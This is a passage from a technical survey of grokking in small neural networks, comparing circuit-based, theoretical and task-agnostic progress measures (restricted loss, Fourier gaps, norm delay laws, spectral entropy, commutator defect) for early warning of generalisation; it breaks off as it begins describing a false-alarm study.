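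Number theory suggests what went wrong. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two nonzero numbers amounts to adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1, and 8 is indeed 1 modulo 7. A network that multiplied this way would need waves in the exponent. When the numbers are put in their ordinary order, such a wave has the same strength at every frequency and consists of either cosines alone or sines alone. This matches the pattern that Furuta and colleagues found, although they don't attempt a full account of the multiplication network. If this explanation is right, the analyst's idea about sparsity was sound and only the order of the numbers was wrong.

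Their measures also give little warning on the tasks where they work. For addition, subtraction and multiplication, the relevant measure reaches its turning point at almost the same time as accuracy levels off. For ab + b, both measures fall, so even a small change to the task can alter which signal to expect.

### Rival accounts of the algorithm

Researchers still disagree about how these networks compute their answers, even in modular addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) distinguishes two circuits, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) summarises both. Each circuit places a and b on a circle. A *clock* circuit adds their angles, which requires multiplying sines and cosines, as in the original account. A *pizza* circuit adds the two points as vectors. The sum points halfway between them, and its direction still contains information about a + b, but its length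 depends on how far apart a and b are. At frequency 1, the vectors for 0 and 56 point in nearly opposite directions, so their sum has a length of only 0.03, compared with 2 for two equal numbers.

A measure that tracked the multiplication of sines and cosines would miss a pizza circuit. Restricted loss is probably safer, since it uses only the part of the output that depends on a + b, which both circuits have to produce. The difference between the circuits may also be less fundamental than it seems. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. (For example, 14 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5.) In a pizza network that adds modulo 59, for instance,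 a neuron of frequency 15 that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to the numbers four places away. Each group of neurons narrows down the possible answers, and the groups together identify the right one.

The dispute over S5 is sharper. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup of *A Toy Model of Universality* and came to a different conclusion. In their account, the neurons detect *cosets*, which are the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. For example, the 24 reorderings that put a given object in a given position form one block. A neuron adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b, and the two cancel exactly when the combined reordering falls into its block. With enough of these neurons, the network can determine where every object goes. Apart from the sign, which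 is a single number, they found no evidence that the network stores or multiplies matrices.

Their most telling experiment replaced the neurons' activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with the absolute value. If all that matters is whether the two numbers cancel, this should help, because each neuron would then respond to every failure to cancel instead of about half of them. Accuracy stayed perfect, and the average loss over 128 networks fell from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement that the matrix account does not predict.

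Yet both accounts predict much the same outputs. The trace of the standard representation counts the positions in which c agrees with the right answer, and counting the blocks they share gives the same number. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Logits that match the traces are therefore poor evidence that a network multiplies matrices.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both sides had overlooked. The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors in the network, such as five evenly spaced ones in four dimensions, which explains why one can see either matrices or blocks. They also tested the explanations more strictly by turning each into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy without trying every input. The program based on their account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy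 for 45% of their S5 networks and ran three times as fast as checking every input. The earlier accounts gave no useful guarantee. More than half the networks still lack a strong guarantee, on a task with only 14,400 inputs.

The dispute matters less for a progress measure than one might expect. The S5 version of restricted loss keeps certain directions of neuron activity, which were chosen using the matrix account. It worked on the main S5 network even if that network never multiplied a matrix, because the blocks produce activity in the same directions. An analyst can be wrong about how a circuit works and still track it, provided they know which part of the activity or output belongs to it. The multiplication example shows that a mistake about the basis is a much more serious problem. Stander and colleagues also have their own measure, the degree to which neurons are constant within blocks.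 It may describe the mechanism better, but in the run they plot it changes abruptly as the validation loss (their held-out loss) becomes small, so it would give less warning than excluded loss.

### The outcome

Even after studying more successful networks, researchers still need to know how a run ends. Chughtai and colleagues trained S5 networks of different sizes, and the smaller ones often failed to generalise. The networks that failed still learned the sign representation early. The sign is part of the generalising solution, but alone it can only narrow the 120 possible answers to 60. A measure that predicted generalisation from the first key representation would have been wrong in every one of these runs. The same signal can also disappear in successful runs, because some small networks that generalised learned the sign and later dropped it to make room for something more useful.

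A run can also have more than one event to predict. In another S5 run, the test loss fell when the standard circuit took over, levelled off while the network learned a five-dimensional representation around epoch 100,000, and then fell again.

### A blind test partway through training

The most direct way to test the circularity problem would be to give an analyst one checkpoint from before generalisation and ask for the circuit, without revealing how the run ended. Some checkpoints should come from runs that never generalised, so that the correct answer is sometimes that there is no circuit. Somebody else would then compare the answers with the finished networks.

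Neither Nanda and colleagues nor Chughtai and colleagues report such a test. Stander and colleagues analysed only fully grokked networks, because these often contain cleaner circuits. Their results still give some idea of how a test might go.

In an easy version of the problem, the analyst already knows the algorithm and only has to identify the key frequencies or representations. This looks promising for modular addition. In the main run, the contributions of the five key frequencies to the logits grew smoothly, and removing any one of them raised the training loss by more as training went on. But Nanda and colleagues plot these curves only for those five. If a dozen frequencies grew at first and most of them later faded, an analyst at epoch 5,000 would have picked many wrong ones. The curves for the other 51 frequencies would show whether this happened.

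For S5, the answer would depend heavily on the checkpoint. The main network learned the sign around epoch 250 and the standard representation around epoch 50,000, and cleanup began at epoch 87,000. At epoch 10,000, the analyst would have found only the sign, which the failed networks learned too. At epoch 60,000, they could probably have named both representations, 27,000 epochs before cleanup. That would give useful early warning, but only to an analyst who already had the list of six representations.

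In the hard version, the researcher doesn't know the algorithm either. One neuron described by Stander and colleagues suggests how difficult this would be. At step 130,000, its activity was almost constant within each of six blocks of 20 reorderings, and a histogram of this kind gave them the idea of cosets. Going by their published figures, the blocks accounted for only about half of the variation in its activity at step 100,000. Someone who already suspected these particular blocks could have confirmed them at that point, but someone without the idea would have seen no clear pattern.

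The easy version would need only a few dozen new runs, some of them without weight decay, and an analyst who doesn't know which are which. The hard version needs a task that nobody has reverse-engineered yet, because anyone qualified to attempt it already knows how networks do addition.

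## Theory: measures derived before training

For a few tasks, an analyst can work out what training must do from the task's exact definition, without a trained network to examine. The clearest example is sparse parity, where Barak and colleagues derived a progress measure by studying the first step of training.

### Sparse parity and the Fourier gap

Each input is a string of n bits, written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. For example, if n is five and the label is the product of the first two bits, the string (+1, −1, −1, +1, +1) has the label −1.

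The loss stays flat because a partly right guess predicts the label no better than chance. Bit 1 alone agrees with the label on exactly 16 of the 32 possible strings, and so does every other product of bits except the right one.

The gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights, contains more information than the error does. One example is a single neuron that outputs the weighted sum of the bits if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. All its weights start at 1, so it is active when the string has more +1s than −1s. With the simple loss that Barak and colleagues use for this example, the first step changes each weight in proportion to the average, over all strings, of the label times that bit, with zero in place of the product when the neuron is inactive.

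For bit 1, the label times the bit is just bit 2, because a bit times itself is 1. Bit 2 is +1 in 11 of the 16 active strings and −1 in the other five, so the average over all 32 strings is 6/32, or 0.1875. For bit 3, which doesn't affect the label, the label times the bit is the product of bits 1, 2 and 3. That product is +1 in seven active strings and −1 in nine, which gives −0.0625. The first step therefore increases the weights on bits 1 and 2 and decreases the other three by a third as much. The neuron's guesses are still no better than chance, but its weights already show which bits determine the label.

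Barak and colleagues call this difference a *Fourier gap*. The Fourier coefficient f̂(T) of a function f for a set of bits T is the average over all inputs of f times the product of the bits in T. If S is the right set, f has a gap of γ when |f̂(S⁻)| ≥ |f̂(S⁺)| + γ for every set S⁻ that leaves out one bit of S and every set S⁺ that adds one. In the example, f is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.125.

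The gap shrinks quickly on larger problems, roughly as n to the power −(k−1)/2. With 51 bits, four of them relevant, the average is about 0.0011 for a relevant bit and 0.00007 for an irrelevant one. The ratio is larger than before, but an estimate from a single example is typically off by about 0.7, so detecting the difference in one step takes hundreds of thousands of examples. With ordinary small batches, the relevant weights can only separate from the irrelevant ones gradually.

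This suggests using the largest change in any weight since the start of training as a progress measure. Computing it doesn't require knowing which bits matter. In Barak and colleagues' plots, it shows steady movement during the plateau, and it behaves differently when the network trains on noise, a useful negative control.

### What the proofs cover

Barak and colleagues prove that a two-layer network learns sparse parity from the Fourier gap, but under conditions that differ from ordinary training. The weights must start at particular values of ±1, and each step must use on the order of n^k examples, or nearly seven million for the 51-bit problem. With batches that large, the network finds the right bits in a single step, so there is hardly any plateau left to explain. Extending the proof to ordinary starting weights would require Fourier gaps for other functions, which remains an open problem.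 For ordinary networks, the measure therefore rests on experiments and on a heuristic argument that many small steps add up to an estimate of the initial gradient.

They also prove that the plateau exists, for an idealised network that divides the bits into k equal blocks, with one relevant bit in each, and multiplies together a weighted sum from every block. On average, only the relevant weights move, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. If k is 3 and all weights start at 1, a relevant weight w obeys dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t), where t is the share of the available time that has passed. For three blocks of 100 bits, this gives:

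| Time elapsed | Relevant weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 49.8% |
| 75% | 4 | 48.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 34% |
| 95% | 20 | 6% |
| 97.5% | 40 | below 0.1% |

The error barely moves for three quarters of the time because the relevant weight competes with 99 irrelevant ones in its block. But 1/w falls along a straight line, so its first few points are enough to extrapolate to the end. The measure can do in this network what Nanda's extrapolation could not do for modular addition, because the equation governing the growth of w is known.

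Ordinary networks also seem to make hidden progress. In a million trials, Barak and colleagues saw no network succeed near the start of training, when a blind search would be most likely to succeed.

However, their proofs do not cover grokking. The networks see fresh examples at every step, so they have nothing to memorise, and training error stays as flat as test error. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) stresses this distinction because a theory of grokking has to explain why test performance stays poor after training accuracy is already high. Barak and colleagues did observe grokking on sparse parity when they reused a small training set and added weight decay, but only experimentally.

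### Deriving the features of group tasks

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) applies a similar approach to modular addition and other group operations. In a two-layer network, the output layer first fits the training data using the hidden layer's random features. Each hidden neuron then changes to increase its "energy", a measure of how closely its activity is related to the right answers. The peaks of this energy are the features that neurons can learn. Tian proves that for addition modulo an odd number, with neurons that square their input, every peak is a wave of a single frequency.

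The Fourier basis can thus be derived from the mathematics of the task, though Nanda had to find it in a trained network. The key frequencies can't be derived this way, because all the peaks have the same height, M/16. For other groups the heights can differ. In S5, the group of 120 reorderings, the formula gives heights of 15 for the sign representation and 3.75 for the four-dimensional ones, which fits Chughtai and colleagues' observation that networks learn the sign long before anything else. However, Tian's derivation came two years after the reverse engineering.

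A theoretical derivation doesn't guarantee early warning either. Gu and colleagues derived their embedding distance from a theorem about weight decay, yet it moves almost in step with the test loss. They define a progress measure as any quantity that shows whether the phenomenon is occurring, a definition that test accuracy would also meet.

### Circuit efficiency

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) ask when training should favour generalisation. They call a circuit *efficient* if it produces large logits with a small weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Weight decay favours the more efficient circuit.

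Their argument about data starts with adding one example to the training set. A generalising circuit already gets the new example right, however large the training set is, so it doesn't have to change. A memorising circuit will usually get it wrong and need extra weight to store it. Memorising therefore takes more weight as the training set grows, but generalising doesn't. With only a handful of examples, memorising presumably takes less weight than generalising, so there should be a *critical dataset size* at which the two take the same amount. The strength of weight decay should not affect this size, since it changes neither circuit's efficiency.

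Varma and colleagues drew two new predictions from this. The first, *ungrokking*, is that a network that has generalised should go back to memorising if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums modulo 113 and then on subsets of 390 to 1,494 sums. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the remaining sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, even though the networks had previously trained on those sums. Accuracy dropped sharply at a subset size that was almost the same for every strength of weight decay. Ungrokking also occurred on nine other tasks.

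The second prediction, *semi-grokking*, is that near the critical size both circuits might determine the output together, so that test accuracy rises late but only part of the way. The theory allows this but doesn't require it, because one circuit could also dominate. Out of 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended in clear semi-grokking, including one with 83% accuracy. In other runs the rise only paused. One network trained on 1,532 examples stayed near 55% for ten million epochs before it reached 100%.

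These theories predicted behaviour that nobody had yet reported, which is rare in this field, but the predictions are mostly qualitative. Varma and colleagues had to estimate the critical size from experiments, and found that it depended on the network's history. One network needed about 2,000 examples to reach 70% accuracy from a random start, while 800 to 1,000 were enough to keep that accuracy during ungrokking. They conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

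The tests of ungrokking and semi-grokking needed only accuracy, but measuring efficiency required some knowledge of the algorithm. Varma and colleagues got networks that only memorise by training on random labels, which takes no such knowledge. For networks that only generalise, they used large training sets and checked that over 95% of the logits' strength came from waves in a + b − c. This check uses the form of the addition algorithm, but it doesn't need the key frequencies because it sums over all 56 frequencies.

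The same calculation yields a progress measure that, unlike restricted loss, takes the memorising circuit into account. It splits the logit of the right answer into the part that comes from the waves and the remainder, which represents memorisation, and checks when the first exceeds the second. In a run that Varma and colleagues picked at random, this had happened by step 1,500. The test loss began to fall at step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. The lead time is promising and the threshold has a natural meaning, but this is only one run. The split also overstates the generalising circuit, since both circuits favour the right answers on the training set.

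For a warning system, efficiency is more useful for judging whether a network will generalise than when. It also suggests a way to make negative controls, by training on far fewer examples than the critical size. Runs just below the size at which networks usually generalise are less suitable, because Varma and colleagues suspect that many of their own such runs would have generalised eventually.

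### Laws for the length of the delay

Several theories from 2025 and 2026 treat the grokking delay as the time weight decay takes to shrink the weights. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), the network first fits the training data quickly, then drifts slowly towards smaller weights that fit it equally well. The paper's analysis applies to regression, where the outputs are numbers, rather than to classification tasks such as modular addition.

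The simplest case is a linear model with more weights than training examples. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves the whole sequence of early fit, long failure and eventual generalisation for this model. Some combinations of its weights don't affect its predictions on the training examples, so only weight decay changes them. Each step multiplies them by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. If ηλ is 0.0001 and the test error comes entirely from these combinations, one can calculate before training that the squared error will take about ln(100)/0.0002, or 23,000, steps to fall by a factor of 100.

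But no circuit forms in such a model, because its features never change. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) points out that delayed generalisation can occur without any change in representation. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) derives exact laws for linear models and finds that the delay in modular addition scales as those laws predict. The weight-decay formula can therefore predict a network's delay without describing what the network is learning.

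For real networks, one research group published three related laws within a few months. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the delay after memorisation is log(V_mem/V_post)/γ, where V_mem is the squared weight norm at memorisation, V_post is the squared norm after grokking, and γ is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks. If the squared norm must fall from 4,000 to 400 at 0.14% per step, the delay is about 1,600 steps. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a similar formula on one setting and applies it to others. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) instead holds the norm fixed by rescaling the weights after every step.

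| Law | What one must know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (Xu and colleagues) | Training settings, starting weights, properties of the data | Proved lower bound on the delay |
| Norm separation (Truong and colleagues, March 2026) | Norm at memorisation; γ and V_post, estimated from the next 50 to 100 steps | Mean error of 34.6% on 60 runs |
| First passage (Truong and colleagues, May 2026) | Norm at memorisation; shrinkage rate and critical norm from earlier runs that grokked | Mean error of 17.7% on 26 new runs |
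| Fixed norm (Truong and colleagues, June 2026) | Critical norm from a run that grokked | Delay grows exponentially with the norm |

The March law looks the most useful for a first warning because it needs no earlier run that grokked. Its accuracy is less impressive than it seems, because all 60 runs had the same training settings and their delays varied by only about 19%. Guessing the average of earlier runs would have been off by roughly 15%. The law also overestimated the delay in 57 runs. Truong and colleagues call this bias conservative, which is fair for deciding how long to keep training, but it is dangerous for a warning because the capability arrives before the predicted date.

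The May result is stronger because the delays in the 26 new runs differed by a factor of 41, so guessing the average would have failed badly. But the method requires an earlier network of the same design that has already grokked, so it is a tool for monitoring a known task.

The June experiments undermine the idea of a critical norm. For addition modulo 59, freely trained networks grokked when their norm had fallen to about 54.6. When Truong and colleagues held the norm at that value, grokking took about 4,100 steps. It took 1,500 steps at a norm 15% lower, 13,400 at a norm 15% higher, and 27,900 at a norm 30% higher. The networks could grok at any of these norms, and only the time required changed. In the May study, none of six networks grokked after the group froze the norm or removed weight decay. The June results suggest that the frozen networks, at least, might have just needed more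 time.

These formulas don't account for whether the labels follow a rule. A network trained on random labels might also reach a high norm and then shrink, and the March formula would then predict a time for generalisation that can never happen. The formula rules out grokking only when V_mem is at most twice the estimated V_post.

The laws also depend on the architecture and the task. With layer normalisation, which rescales activity inside the network, the total norm no longer controls the delay. On sparse parity, the March study found that networks memorised and generalised at about the same time while their norm increased. The law correctly predicts no delay there, but it doesn't predict when the network will learn the task. Lin and Wang's networks grokked after a long plateau in which the norm hardly changed. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* presents a model in which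 the delay persists without weight decay, so a shrinking norm can't be the only cause.

### Which capabilities have a formal description

Theory can avoid the circularity problem, but it requires a formal description of the task instead of knowledge of the circuit, and few tasks have one that is detailed enough. For sparse parity, Barak and colleagues needed the rule that produces the labels, the exact distribution of the inputs (every string equally likely), and a type of neuron whose Fourier coefficients they could calculate. Tian needed the multiplication table of a group and a large body of existing group theory.

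A precise rule for the right answer isn't enough to derive a progress measure before training. Chess has exact rules, but nobody can derive from them which features a strong chess network will learn. In software security, one can check whether an attack works, but there is no simple distribution of programs and no known list of features to look for. Persuasion and deception don't even have an agreed rule for the right answer. Measures are easiest to derive for parity, modular arithmetic and other group operations, but nobody needs to be warned about those capabilities.

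Circuit efficiency requires less detail about the task, but Varma and colleagues doubt that it applies neatly to realistic models. These contain many families of circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, which differ in efficiency and in how fast they form. In modular addition the transition is sharp because there are no circuits of intermediate efficiency between the efficient generalising circuit and the inefficient memorising one. The norm laws require no description of the task, but a language model has only one total weight norm for all its skills, so we could not tell from a change in it which skill was about to emerge.

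In larger models, theory could most plausibly be applied to components of a capability. One candidate is a subtask like sparse parity, in which a network must find a few relevant inputs among many and gets no partial credit for finding only some of them. Barak and colleagues leave open how often language processing or program synthesis contains such subtasks. If researchers could identify one in advance, they would have reason to expect hidden progress on it and some idea of which weights to watch.

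## Controlled training runs: measures that use no knowledge of the circuit

Task-agnostic measures are an alternative when nobody can describe a task exactly enough for theory. Researchers have proposed many of them, most in 2026, and tested them on small networks that grok. Most move before test accuracy does. But few of the studies include networks that never generalise, and in the studies that do, the same movement often appears in those networks too.

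### Distances between classes

A network that has learned multiplication modulo 97 should treat 2 × 3 and 1 × 6 in much the same way, because both have the answer 6. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measures how far this has happened in the second-to-last layer. A *class* consists of all held-out inputs with the same right answer, and its centre is the network's average activity over those inputs. The measure is

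R = B / (S + ε),

where B is the mean squared distance between the centres of two classes, S is the mean squared distance between an input and the centre of its own class, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the centres are 2 units apart and the inputs lie 1 unit from their centres, R is 4.

R is never quite zero, even if the network scatters the inputs at random. Golwala uses at most 1,500 inputs, or about 15 per class, so the class averages would differ a little by chance and R would be about 0.14. The alarm goes off when R exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. If the inputs are still scattered at random at that step, the threshold is about 0.35. At that value, the inputs of each class are still widely spread compared with the distances between the class averages.

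In the main experiment, eight one-layer transformers with different random starts learned multiplication modulo 97 from 30% of the products. The runs grokked between steps 4,200 and 5,900, and the alarm always sounded before held-out accuracy reached 95%, with a lead time of 950 ± 250 steps. A similar alarm based on a falling weight norm came too late every time, by 450 steps on average. In five further runs, the ratio alarm still sounded early, but its lead time varied from 200 to 2,000 steps, so it did not show how soon a model would generalise. When Golwala stopped these runs 200 steps after the alarm, held-out accuracy ranged from 7% to 99%.

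Single runs under other conditions gave these results:

| Task | Alarm (step) | Grokking (step) | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic, 50% of examples | 3,100 | 3,100 | 0 |
| Modular arithmetic, 40% of examples | 3,500 | 3,000 | −500 |
| Modular arithmetic, 30% of examples | 3,300 | 3,800 | 500 |
| Modular arithmetic, 20% of examples | 12,400 | 15,800 | 3,400 |
| Division modulo 97 | 6,200 | 9,100 | 2,900 |
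| S5 (reorderings of five objects) | 5,400 | 20,200 | 14,800 |

The alarm compares R with its value at step 3,000, so it can't sound before then, and the networks in the first two rows had generalised by step 3,100. This is a simpler explanation of those rows than Golwala's, which is that the classes separate at the same time as accuracy improves when data are plentiful. Golwala chose step 3,000 because early fluctuations have settled by then, but someone watching an unfamiliar task would not know which step to choose. The ratio added relatively little on S5, even though the result looks impressive, because the weight norm also gave an alarm 12,600 steps ahead.

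Golwala also changed the optimiser's settings when the alarm sounded, with three runs per change. Raising the learning rate fivefold or the weight decay threefold brought grokking forward from step 5,567 to about 5,000 on average. Cutting weight decay to a tenth delayed it to step 16,267, and after a similar cut in the learning rate, only one of the three networks grokked within 20,000 steps. Golwala takes this as a sign that the ratio tracks a condition for generalisation. But weight decay and the learning rate affect grokking anyway, so showing this would require making the same changes at other times and getting a different result.

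The ratio requires no knowledge of the circuit, but it requires held-out questions and their correct answers, so whoever computes it must already have decided which capability to look for. Every network grokked unless Golwala intervened, so the experiments don't provide a false-alarm rate.

### Representation and readout

*Two Speeds of Learning* presents the separation of classes as one of two concurrent processes. It divides a network into an encoder φ, which turns an input x into internal activity, and a readout matrix W, which turns that activity into logits, so the output is f(x) = Wφ(x). In its account of grokking, the readout quickly adapts to the training examples while the encoder improves slowly.

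The study measures the encoder by projecting its activity onto randomly chosen directions. The *critical dimension* is the smallest number of directions at which linear boundaries still separate the classes at least half the time. A well-organised encoder has a low critical dimension because its classes remain separable even after the projection discards most of the information. On modular addition, S5 and sparse parity, between 5% and 50% of the total drop in critical dimension on test data came before test accuracy started to rise. So the encoder improved during the plateau, but in some networks by very little.

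A second tool is the *linear probe*, a new readout fitted to the encoder's activity using the same training examples. If the probe answers held-out questions correctly and the network does not, the encoder already contains what the capability needs, and the network's own readout causes the errors. Restricted loss similarly separates a good circuit from a bad output, but the probe needs only labels, not the key frequencies that restricted loss requires.

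The study also compares how well the encoder's activity matches the labels on training examples and on test examples. The gap between the two shows whether further training of the readout would favour the training examples. This gap was large during the plateau and closed as the networks generalised. It was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking.

One of the examples shows that a late jump in test accuracy does not always follow hidden progress. Earlier researchers had produced grokking on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, by training on only 1,000 images and multiplying the starting weights by more than four. During the plateau before test accuracy rose to about 80%, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, which means the encoder was getting worse. A measure that detects improvement in the encoder would therefore have given no warning for most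 of the run. The delay disappeared with ordinary starting weights and more data.

*Two Speeds of Learning* uses these quantities for diagnosis and sets no alarm threshold, so it gives no lead times. Using the probe as an alarm would require choosing how far ahead of the network it must be.

### Spectral entropy

It is also possible to measure the organisation of a network's activity without labels. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure how many directions the activity in the second-to-last layer makes use of. They run 512 inputs through the network and calculate the variance of the activity along d perpendicular directions (the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix). If pₖ is the share of the total variance in direction k, the normalised spectral entropy is

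H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_d log p_d) / log d.

H is 1 if all directions have equal variance and 0 if a single direction has all of it. These networks have 128 dimensions, so variance spread evenly over m directions gives H = log m / log 128. The typical starting value of 0.78 corresponds to an even spread over about 44 directions, and 0.609 to about 19.

Ten networks learned addition modulo 97 from 20% of the sums and reached 99% test accuracy after 14,360 steps on average. Truong and colleagues report that the entropy fell below a critical threshold of 0.609 in all ten, with a mean lead time of 1,020 steps. But the threshold and the lead time come from different rules.

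The threshold of 0.609 is the average entropy at the grokking step. If entropy falls steadily, as the paper describes, a network that groks at an above-average entropy will cross the threshold only after grokking. In five repeat runs, the entropy at grokking was 0.555, 0.607, 0.617, 0.621 and 0.654, so three of the networks generalised while still above the threshold.

The lead time of 1,020 steps comes from a rule that triggers when the entropy drops by more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps. This rule does not depend on the final entropy, and it triggered before grokking in all ten runs. On S5 it triggered before grokking in only five of ten runs, which Truong and colleagues attribute to the much shorter plateau on that task.

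They also fitted a formula for the time left until grokking:

remaining steps = 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65.

At an entropy of 0.709, this predicts about 5,500 more steps. The 95% prediction interval extends roughly 6,000 steps either way, so the network could be about to grok or more than 11,000 steps away from it. The paper's average error of 4.1% is a percentage of the whole training time and applies to forecasts made one step before grokking, when predicting immediate grokking would have been more accurate.

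To test whether the fall in entropy matters, Truong and colleagues interfered with it by replacing each example's activity, at every training step, with a blend of 90% its own and 10% another example's. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps, and by about 8,300 when they also rescaled the weights to keep the norm on its usual course. The delay fits their theory, but blending also makes the task harder, because some of the activity comes from the wrong example. They acknowledge that blending may have had other effects on training that they did not measure. They also report that all ten networks eventually grokked even though blending kept the entropy above the threshold, which would mean that crossing it isn't necessary for generalisation.

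Low entropy isn't sufficient for grokking either. Truong and colleagues trained an MLP, a simpler network without attention, on addition modulo 41. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far lower than in any network that grokked, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. They suggest that this type of network is unsuited to learning waves. That can't be the whole explanation, since other researchers have trained networks without attention that add well.

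In this case, knowledge of the circuit would have prevented a false alarm. Truong and colleagues also measured *Fourier alignment*, which is how closely the ten strongest directions of activity follow waves in a + b. In the transformers, alignment rose from about 0.12 to 0.62 while the entropy fell, and the two had an average correlation of −0.82 before grokking. (This correlation is less informative than it looks, because any two quantities that drift steadily in opposite directions will correlate strongly.) In the MLP that failed, alignment never rose above about 0.05. The entropy showed that the MLP was concentrating its activity in a few directions, but recognizing that they were the wrong ones required knowing to look for waves.

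### The order of two gradient steps

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, examines the loss surface, meaning the way the loss changes as the weights change. The *commutator defect* measures whether the order of two training steps matters. One takes two random batches of training examples, A and B, and updates a copy of the network first on A and then on B. A second copy gets the same updates in reverse order. The defect is

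D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖),

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the two sets of final weights, g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting point, and η is the step size.

Suppose a network has a single weight, which starts at 3. A step on batch A moves it 10% of the way towards 0, and a step on batch B moves it 10% of the way towards 1. With A first, the weight goes from 3 to 2.7 and then to 2.53. With B first, it goes to 2.8 and then to 2.52. The results differ by 0.01, and dividing this by the product of the two initial step lengths, 0.3 and 0.2, gives a defect of 0.17. If the gradients were the same everywhere, the order would not matter and the defect would be zero. A large defect therefore indicates a strongly curved loss surface.

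Xu's alarm triggers when the defect is above 20 and has reached ten times its baseline, which is the median of the first three measurements. It requires no held-out data or knowledge of the circuit. In 12 runs on four operations modulo 97, it triggered 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, applied the same rule to two very different tasks. In SCAN, the network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In Dyck, it reads a string of brackets and tracks how deeply they are nested. Among the runs that grokked, the alarm came before grokking in 11 of 12 on SCAN and all 15 on Dyck. The remaining SCAN run had no alarm. At the lowest learning rates, the lead time was more than 95% of the time to grokking.

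These are the longest lead times of any measure here, but the alarm contains little information about when the network will grok. Runs with the same settings and different random starts show this clearly:

| Task and learning rate | Alarm (step) | Grokking (step) |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 | 2,900 |
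| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 | 4,400 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 | 7,500 |

The lead times are long mainly because the alarm goes off near the start of training. A fixed alarm at step 1,000 would have preceded grokking in all 27 runs, including the one that the defect missed.

Xu also found that lead time grows slightly faster than in proportion to grokking time, with an exponent of 1.18 on SCAN, and concludes that the warning improves as training gets slower. The clock produces almost the same law, since subtracting 1,000 from the grokking step in each of the 11 SCAN runs and fitting the same formula gives an exponent of 1.21. We can therefore learn little about the defect from this law, because it follows from subtracting a small number from a large one.

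Two of the modular arithmetic tasks, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, serve as negative controls because the networks did not learn them under the same training settings. Test accuracy on these tasks never exceeded 78%. The defect grew to at most 47 times its baseline on them, compared with at least 513 times on the four tasks that the networks learned. Xu points out that this gap is visible only in retrospect, because the curves overlap early in training. Growth of 30 to 50 times is well above the alarm's relative threshold of ten. Xu concludes that a rise in the defect is necessary for grokking but not sufficient. The silent SCAN run casts some doubt on whether it is necessary, at least for a rise as large as the alarm requires.

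The later paper reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, meaning that none of the six grokked. This result doesn't measure how often the alarm sounded in those runs.

The effects of Xu's interventions depended on the task. Pushing the weights in the direction of the defect made no difference on modular arithmetic, where all 27 networks grokked at about the usual time. On Dyck, a single such push made grokking happen earlier, at step 1,500 instead of about 2,900, but on SCAN it prevented grokking. With milder random noise, grokking on SCAN came at about step 8,500, compared with 9,500 for the fastest ordinary run.

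Suppression had a more consistent effect. Xu removed the part of each update that lay outside the main directions in which the weights had moved during an earlier, complete run. This delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. On modular arithmetic, however, complete suppression also prevented grokking when Xu chose the directions at random, because 16 directions are too few for a network with 290,000 weights. Partial suppression is more convincing evidence because it delayed grokking by 20 to 25% with the directions from the earlier run and hardly at all with random ones. This shows that the network needs to move in directions other than its main ones, but not that the defect gives good early warning of grokking.

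### A measured false-alarm rate

Wang and colleagues evaluated their alarm on runs that failed as well as on runs that grokked. At each step, they recorded the log-probability that the network gave to the right answer on each of 100 training examples, and summarised the 100 values by 19 percentiles. They then fitted a linear rule to the changes in the percentiles within a window of training. The *residual* is the size of the rule's error divided by the size of the percentiles. It is high when the network's outputs are changing in a way that a linear rule can't reproduce.

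They tested three alarm rules on new runs of modular addition, of which five grokked and 12 did not:

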